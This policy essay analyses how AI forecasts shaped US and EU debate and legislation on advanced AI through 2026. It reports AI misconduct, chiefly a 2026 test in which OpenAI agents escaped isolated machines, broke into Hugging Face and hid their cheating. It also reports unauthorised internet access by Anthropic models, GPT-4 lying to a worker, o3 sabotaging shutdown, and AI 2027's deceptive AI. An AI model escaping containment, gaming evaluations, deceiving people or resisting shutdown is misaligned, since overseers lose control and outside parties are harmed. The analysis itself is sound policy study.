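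Aschenbrenner writes that his "main claim" about the government project "is not normative, but descriptive". Yet he titles a later section of the same chapter "Why The Project is the only way" and repeatedly says that America will need the government. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that the essay helps to create the dangerous race he claims only to describe. That criticism seems right about the essay's tone, but whether the essay made a race more likely depends on who acted on it.

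Aschenbrenner expects further leaps in AI to make China's leaders realize what they would lose by falling behind, so he thinks America should assume China will make a full effort to build AGI. He admits he does not know what those leaders intend, but sets out their record of repression and concludes that the free world must win the race. He also retells the story of Szilard and the $6,000 grant as an example of officials who were slow to see what was coming. Belfield had used the same story to warn about racing a rival who was not competing.

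### The commission's first recommendation

On 19 November 2024, five months after the essay came out, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*, which made 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The leaders of both parties in Congress appoint the twelve commissioners, all of whom voted for the report.

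The commission wanted Congress to authorize multiyear government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX" rating, its highest priority. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* explains that a DX rating would put the government first in line for any Nvidia chips and electrical transformers the project needed, but would not let officials seize them. The cost might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

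Aschenbrenner had predicted that Washington would soon ask whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project, but this is weak evidence that he influenced the commission's proposal. Commenters on a forum post, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, suspected a connection, but none of them gave evidence of one. A draft or an interview in which a commissioner mentioned his essay would be much better evidence.

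Commissioner Michael Kuiken's account suggests a less direct route. He told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues, and he explained it without mentioning Aschenbrenner. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later proposal for such a programme, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before the essay made it mainstream. Kuiken may have got it from the essay or from people who had discussed it earlier.

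If the commission took its idea from Aschenbrenner's essay, it left out most of his conditions. Aschenbrenner expected the project to begin around 2027, after alarming demonstrations had convinced most experts, while the commission wanted Congress to start at once. He also wrote at length about protecting AI laboratories from Chinese spies and keeping control of superintelligence, neither of which the recommendation covers. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken said there were risks along the way but that he would rather America had the technology than China.

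The evidence that China was racing towards AGI was thin. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The report runs to nearly 800 pages and has a detailed chapter on competition in AI and other technologies, yet Hyperdimensional found no mention of AGI outside the recommendation itself and thought the passage read like an insertion. In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but the plan set targets for the size of the industry and did not describe a race to superintelligence.

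The recommendation also defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that only equalled humans would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so Congress could not have told when the programme had succeeded.

Kuiken told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report it, so his reasoning did not require evidence that China was racing. His concern had some basis. The first Soviet atomic bomb had surprised Americans, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many of them with a model close to the best American ones, although a company's good model does not show that its government has a crash programme. But under Kuiken's rule, a lack of evidence can never count against the existence of a race, a flaw that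 also contributed to the missile gap error.

Congress did not fund the project. In February 2025, Axios reported that members were busy with the budget and that commissioners were still circulating the report. That December, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study AI more advanced than today's, including AGI, and rivals' work on it. This smaller step was sensible because a committee can look for the evidence that the commission had not provided. President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission did compare its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose was to use AI for scientific research.

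By 2025, the vocabulary of AI forecasts had reached Congress. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing of the House committee on China that year at which Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody should release American or Chinese AI until it was known to be safe. These members had heard about both the race with China and the danger of losing control of AI, and not all of them concluded that America should simply go faster.

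### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be a serious mistake. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper describes a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese citizens. It argues that China could watch the compound by satellite and would not wait passively for the United States to dominate it or lose control of its AI.

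They added the desert compound themselves. The commission had asked for contracts and priority orders without specifying a location. But their objection would apply to any large project that China could detect and saw as an attempt to dominate it.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries already deter one another from trying to build superintelligence alone, because each can expect its rivals to stop it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Rivals would have reason to act because the country might lose control of the AI or use it against them. The rivals could start by spying, then bribe insiders or hack the training process to make the AI turn out badly. After that they could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it.

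The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is weakest on what triggers an attack. A nuclear-armed country threatens to retaliate for a strike that everybody would see. Under MAIM, a country threatens to act first, against something its rival is still building, and must decide when ordinary AI research has become a bid for dominance. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem in a 2025 essay.

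Mistakes could be common even with good spies. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and a rival's analysts flag 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. If the rival attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be ordinary companies.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. The worm caused a delay, but Iran replaced the machines and later enriched far more uranium. A delay might be enough if the two sides used it to negotiate, though the sabotage would also lead the victim to protect itself better.

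*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening them with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might start the war that the strategy is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a data centre would take several times as long as building an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that rivals could still bribe its staff.

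*Superintelligence Strategy* says that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) "already describes" the position of the AI powers, but also that it is only "potentially stable". To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments agree in advance on how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of those centres to be reassured. An official who took the first claim literally might think no further action was needed.

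American companies have openly pursued superintelligence since the paper came out, and nobody has reported a foreign attack that stopped them. China may not yet regard these companies as a mortal threat, or the sabotage may be secret. But MAIM is hard to call the default when no government has publicly adopted it and the projects it is supposed to deter are going ahead.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, released in April 2025, has been more widely read than either. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 exercises in which people played the companies and governments, took comments from more than 100 readers, and published separate forecasts of computing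 power, security and the speed of progress.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in early 2027. By the autumn, OpenBrain has an AI that does research better than any human, and its staff find signs that the AI is deceiving them. China is only a few months behind. A small committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using the AI.

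AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the suspect AI because it fears falling behind China, and within a few years the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee stops using that AI and builds a safer one, and America still has enough of a lead to reach a settlement with China. AI 2027 states that its goal is accuracy and that neither ending is a recommendation.

Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027* and was worried about its subject. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. He hoped the Pope would provide some of the moral leadership that governments could not.

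This is close to the argument that persuades the committee in the fatal ending. Vance may have remembered the story's race with China better than its warning. Or he may have understood both and still thought the problem unsolved. That would be a fair response, since the better ending depends on a lead that America might not have. His remarks show that he read the story, but he was already hostile to strict AI regulation. In a speech in Paris three months earlier, he had said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

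Critics disagreed about what the story would encourage. Saffron Huang, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, complained that it made a frightening outcome seem unavoidable, and so more likely, while hiding the points where people could still change course. The fatal ending was meant as a warning against racing. Supporters of a pause can cite that ending, in which racing kills everyone, while supporters of racing can point out that America can risk slowing down in the story only because it is ahead.

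### Why detail persuades

In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described one reason such stories are convincing. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked one group of professional analysts to estimate the chance that America and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The two groups had 115 analysts in total.

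The second event cannot be more likely than the first. Every future in which the Soviets invade Poland and relations end is also one in which relations end, and there are others in which they end for a different reason. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which is never more than P(B).

Yet the typical estimate was 0.47 per cent for the two events together and 0.14 per cent for the break alone. Analysts asked only about the break had to think of reasons for it themselves, and most probably thought of too few. When the question included the invasion, they had a cause and judged how coherent the story was.

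*AI 2027* gives specific causes for many of its events. The theft of a model explains why the American government gets involved, and China being only a few months behind explains why the oversight committee votes to continue development. Each added cause makes the next event easier to believe, but it also makes the whole sequence less likely, because every part of it has to happen. An official who finds the story convincing should separately estimate the chance that AI will automate AI research by a given date, without assuming the theft or the committee's vote.

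A scenario's main claim can be true even if some of its details are wrong. AI could automate research without China stealing anything, just as relations in the experiment could have ended without an invasion. Detailed scenarios can still be useful, because writing out the steps makes forecasters notice when two of their expectations conflict. A reader who rejects a scenario because one detail looks silly makes a different mistake, since the danger might not depend on that detail.

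### The later dates

The title of AI 2027 caused more trouble than its scenario. Few readers would guess from it that several of the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the key events, but did not think the events were more likely than not to happen by then. Suppose the chances are 5 per cent for 2026, 20 for 2027, 17 for 2028, 12 for 2029 and 46 for later years or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the total does not pass 50 per cent until 2029.

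Some of the calculations behind the date were also fragile. The authors used measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which had been doubling every few months, and gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out what this implies. If the first doubling takes six months, the time for all the doublings that could ever happen is

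6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / 0.1 = 60 months.

In this version of the model, AI can do tasks of unlimited length within five years, whether it starts with tasks that take a minute or a week. Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in "AI 2027" and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained that people who call something "AI 2027" and think six months later that it should be 2030 ought to change the branding. The next month Kokotajlo and his co-authors published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than their old one had.

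Krishnan had a point about the title, because many people had heard only the date. But forecasters are right to change a date when new evidence arrives. A three-year delay also makes little difference to a government that would need several years to prepare.

The dates have since moved in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a subcommittee on 30 September that there was about a 50 per cent chance of AI doing the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. In the story, AI reaches roughly this point in the autumn of 2027. He called the 50 per cent figure a personal guess and said it was unclear when companies would succeed.

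In his five-minute statement, Kokotajlo described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI and did not mention China. He asked the senators for much more openness from AI companies, and for a cut in the share of computing power that the two companies use for AI research, from about half to perhaps a tenth. If their total computing power grew threefold a year, the rate Aschenbrenner had used for training, the amount used for research would recover from this fivefold cut in about a year and a half, and the senators would still have to decide what to do in that time.

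AI advanced faster than most people had forecast, so the revised dates were not proof that it had been overhyped. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

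Todd's results suggest that an official who followed the cautious majority of forecasters would have prepared too late, and one who believed only the boldest would have prepared somewhat early. The results mostly concern things that are easy to measure, such as test scores and revenue, so they do not establish when AI will run a research laboratory by itself or whether it would then escape control.

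### From forecast to recommendation

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the small research group that Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Unlike *AI 2027*, it recommends a strategy. The name comes from a ranking of strategies by how much political will they need. Plan A needs the most, because it depends on America, China and others agreeing to slow AI development together. Under Plan D, only a few people inside a company are trying to make its AI safe.

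The label lets readers of Plan A go straight to whether it would work, instead of arguing about what its authors wanted, as readers of *AI 2027* did. The hard part is getting China and America to agree and then checking that they comply. Aschenbrenner thought such a treaty would collapse because breaking it would be so tempting, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that without a way to verify compliance, each side would carry on in secret.

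AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* proposes steps that a government could take before any treaty. Congress could set up a select committee on AGI. Officials could keep a registry of AI chips and prepare equipment that would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. The group says it is entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies, which is more useful to an official than equal confidence in everything. A registry would help enforce export controls even if superintelligence never arrives, but the data centre equipment is harder to justify unless a treaty is likely.

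President Trump said in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins. His statement comes close to summarizing the China chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay. Trump may have learned of the essay through his daughter Ivanka, who had recommended it online two years earlier. His vice president had read *AI 2027*.

But leaders were describing AI as a race between countries long before either text existed. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2019 Trump signed an order on keeping America's lead in AI, and in 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt warned that America was unprepared to compete with China in it. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and had criticised the idea of an AGI Manhattan Project, helped draft it.

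Only the word "superintelligence" is new in Trump's remark, and he could have heard it from many people. Meta named a laboratory after it in 2025, and the heads of other AI companies use it often. The forecasts may have helped make the word respectable in Washington, but Trump already held a version of the much older belief that the leader in a powerful technology takes everything.

The remark also leaves out a condition that all these authors considered essential, that the winner must be able to control what it has built. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a race might hand victory "not to any state, but to the AIs themselves". In the fatal ending of *AI 2027*, America is ahead of China throughout.

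## Extinction warnings in AI law, 2023–2026

Politicians were repeating warnings about losing control of AI two years before *AI 2027* appeared. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, date or remedy, and it was short enough for people who disagreed about much else to sign.

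Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence accurately in her annual address to the European Parliament that September and used it to support an international panel of AI experts and the EU's AI Act. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, so the warning cannot have caused it. The warning probably did not cause the Act's rules for the largest models either, because two parliamentary committees had voted for rules on such models on 11 May, before the statement came out. ChatGPT's sudden success is a simpler explanation for those rules. The final law refers to "systemic risk" and never mentions extinction.

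### Counting operations

Lawmakers wanted to single out the most dangerous models, but nobody could measure danger directly. They used the amount of computing that went into training a model, counted in operations such as a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of words or word-pieces in the training text,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion word-pieces. That makes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

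President Biden's October 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against model theft and their safety test results. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵. A company whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Llama 3.1 was above the EU threshold but below the American one.

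Neither set of drafters claimed that a model becomes dangerous at a particular amount of computing. Biden's threshold was a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote a better one, and no known model had yet reached it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the department had finished the replacement. The AI Act describes computing as one approximation of a model's capabilities. A company can argue that its model is safe despite being above the Act's threshold, and the Commission can add models below it.

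AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds in 2024 as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued the same year that they were short-sighted because the link between computing power and capability keeps changing. Both were right. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below either threshold. Companies also keep building larger models, so a threshold meant for a few exceptional systems soon covers dozens of ordinary ones.

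The threshold, like Reinhart and Rogoff's 90 per cent, was chosen for convenience, but the number matters less than what happens to a company that exceeds it. A badly placed threshold wastes some staff time if the company only has to report to the government, but if the consequence is a ban, the same mistake could stop useful research or miss a dangerous model altogether.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Main consequence |
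|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023, revoked) | 10²⁶ operations | Report to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, off-switch, audits, possible liability |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans, report incidents |
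| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | 10²⁵ operations | Stop development until a new department is ready |

### California asks for evidence

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee in the US House of Representatives, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms that were already visible.

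Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that he agreed the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but that rules should rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. He also objected that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, which was a reason to cover more models or choose them differently, but a weak reason to have no law. He had been under heavy pressure from technology companies and members of Congress in his own party, so the lack of evidence may not have been decisive.

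Newsom asked a group of academics for the missing analysis. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group nevertheless rejected the idea that governments should wait for harm to occur, arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The group was unsure whether the people warning of extreme risks were right, but said that inaction would have severe consequences if they were. It recommended openness, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, and advised against relying on computing thresholds alone.

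Wiener already had a smaller whistleblower-protection bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July 2025, three weeks after the report, he added requirements for companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed the bill that September. The amendments are good evidence of instrumental use, because they came soon after the report and moved the bill in the direction the experts had recommended.

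SB 53 does not require an off-switch or impose a duty of care, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It still defines most reportable incidents by injury. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily harm. A model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore argue that it did not have to report a large break-in by its own AI agents during a test if nobody was hurt.

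### The break-in and the bills

Such a break-in happened in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to be isolated, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes over a thousand agents looking for the answers to their assignment, hiding their cheating and acknowledging to one another that they were breaking the rules. METR, an independent evaluator, gave a somewhat different account in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them and, to a lesser extent, to steal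 the answers.

OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had also got into four other public services. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes similar failures at other companies. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered real organisations' systems without permission. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company after somebody set up a test wrongly.

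A researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him.

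Several of the bills that followed the break-in and the warnings were already under way. On 23 July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to make companies keep a means of shutting their models down. Lieu said the OpenAI incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards, but a draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act, also on 23 July. They had circulated a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), in early June, and its first part was already about governing the most advanced AI.

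Senator Bernie Sanders had also made up his mind before the incidents. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, a bill to stop data centre construction until Congress passed laws on AI. Its first finding is that leading experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. The incidents gave him new examples and probably a larger audience.

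Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it three weeks later. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity," Sanders said in the press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Scientists have been less definite than this. The 2023 statement called extinction a risk but gave no probability, and when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers later that year, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Casar was more cautious in the same press release, saying that superintelligence "could" kill countless people.

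The permanent ban that Sanders and Casar proposed also goes further than one of the best-known calls for a prohibition. In October 2025, a large group of scientists and public figures asked for a ban on superintelligence only until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported building it.

Two of the bill's supporters who work at AI companies disagree about the danger. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind thought a catastrophe for humanity was the most likely outcome. The experts who raised their hands for President Ford in 1976 also agreed on a measure without comparing their estimates.

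### What the ban would cover

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This would have banned AGI as well. By 23 September the definition covered AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. It also covered AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

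The later version is narrower but still vague, because it does not say which humans a system must exceed, or by how much. Today's best models might already qualify in most academic subjects if the standard is an average adult, but far fewer would if it is the leading expert in each subject. The second part of the definition is harder to test, because no developer can safely run a direct test of whether a model is able to overthrow a government.

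Existing models are more likely to fall under another part of the bill. It would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six of these and that one is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* describe others on the list. Together the three accounts mention these traits:

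| Trait | Evidence from existing models |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research or greatly accelerating it | METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research |
| Making unauthorised cyberattacks | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | In 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule this out |
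| Deceiving humans | In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a worker it had poor eyesight to get help with a puzzle that screens out robots |
| Modifying its own functions or improving itself | In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, found a way to train Gemini about 1 per cent faster |
| Evading shutdown | In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow it |

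The evidence is stronger for some traits than others. OpenAI's agents clearly carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Anthropic's latest models probably meet the research test, though lawyers could argue about whether METR's doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating. The weapons evidence shows that a company was being careful, but it does not prove that a model could help much. AlphaEvolve improved the training of its own family of models, but engineers chose the task and applied the result.

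Deception is the trait that would cover the most systems. Nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, and in tests many have done so without being asked. A court might require more deliberate deception, but on the plainest reading, this trait alone would cover systems that hundreds of millions of people use.

Journalists disagree about which existing AI systems the bill would ban. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill "wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot", because it focuses on superintelligence, dangerous capabilities and advanced systems. Reason, a libertarian magazine that dislikes the bill, argues that it would outlaw the leading companies' current models. Reason has the better case on those models, because the bill's sponsors say in their press release that today's AI can hack into computers and automate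 research. Tom's Guide may still be right about older and weaker chatbots if courts read the deception trait narrowly.

The sponsors may want this result. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI that replaces humans in developing new AI, and the new department would supervise the removal of such capabilities from existing models. If so, the literal reading is correct, and voters should know that the bill applies to models already in use. But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. On a press call, he said it targeted recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams describes as AI building better versions of itself without human input. The listed trait is broader, since a tool that helps human researchers work much faster could also "greatly accelerate" research.

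The pause, a separate part of the bill, applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The new department's secretary would adjust that threshold each year. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Read literally, this would prevent a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw it found during the pause. The pause might also last a long time, since few government departments ever fill every post.

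### Twenty years in prison

Individuals who recklessly break certain parts of the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Employees who do not make the decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their assets, and the government could dissolve them, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair on length, and American law is harsher on nuclear weapons, with a minimum of 25 years for illegally making or possessing one. But that offence requires a person to act knowingly. Recklessness, which means ignoring a serious risk that one is aware of, is easier to prove. It is also harder for AI researchers to avoid, because they often discover what a model can do only after training it, and anyone who has read about the Hugging Face break-in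 is aware that a new model might have a banned trait.

Severe penalties could be justified if the danger is as great as the sponsors believe, but they would also make vague wording much more harmful. A careful company would avoid anything that might count as a precursor, including some safety research, since researchers study deception partly by building models that deceive.

### "Imminent catastrophic risk"

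The Frontier Act has almost the opposite problem to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which forbids a trait because of what it could lead to, however unlikely that is. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development only if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Suppose officials believe a training programme has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe in three years. Sanders and Casar's bill would make the programme illegal if the model had a listed trait. Under the Frontier Act, the secretary would struggle to call the danger imminent, even though a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is very high. By the time the danger became imminent, the model might have been copied to many computers or be able to hide what it was doing.

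In hazardous waste cases, American courts have accepted that a danger is "imminent" if the threat exists now, even when nobody would fall ill for years. A court that read the Frontier Act this way might let the secretary act on evidence that a model was already evading control. A company facing suspension would argue that "imminent" means "about to happen", but Congress could avoid the dispute by defining the word.

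The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met the test, because nobody could have shown beforehand that it was imminent and it did not do catastrophic damage. Other parts of the Frontier Act, which do not depend on proof of imminent danger, might have helped more. The act would require audits of AI companies and create an official to license independent assessors, who might have noticed that OpenAI's test computers were poorly isolated.

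The AI Kill Switch Act contains almost no predictions. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would generally apply to systems built with more than $100 million of computing and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut a model down completely. Shutting down an out-of-control model would be useful whether it threatened humanity or one company's servers. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day.

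Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026:

| Bill | Status |
|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Introduced 23 and 24 September, in committee |
| Frontier Act | Introduced 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, which would set standards for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced 9 September |
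| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Introduced September 2025 |

According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the last of these would cover any developer that starts a training run above 10²⁶ operations, including those that release their models openly. In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were also revising an older AI safety bill.

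All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. HK01 reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House version of the ban, wants it at the top of their agenda. Casar thinks some Republicans might support his proposed "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. Its drafters will need to define that phrase, which the original bill uses only once and does not define. Trump could veto either measure, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

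### How much evidence is enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base restrictions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They considered three ways to make such an estimate. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but AI has never caused the extinction of a species like ours. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which in their view produces only guesses that look precise because they are stated as numbers.

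They also doubted that a good record on ordinary forecasts helps much with very rare events. A calculation supports them. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance each, and none happens. The chance of that outcome is 37 per cent if the forecasts were right and 90 per cent if the true chance of each disaster was 0.1 per cent. The record slightly favours the lower figure but could easily have come from either.

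In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. This eightfold difference matters less for some decisions than Narayanan and Kapoor's title implies. Even at the lower figure, a measure that removed a thousandth of the risk would be worth about $30 billion, counting only the 8 billion people alive now and valuing each life at $1 million, far less than American regulators use.

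But one official could use this arithmetic to justify a ban, and another could use it to justify building superintelligence before China does. Neither has evidence for the figure of a thousandth, and either policy could increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that officials cannot use a probability of extinction to choose between policies, though their argument does not show that the danger is too small to address.

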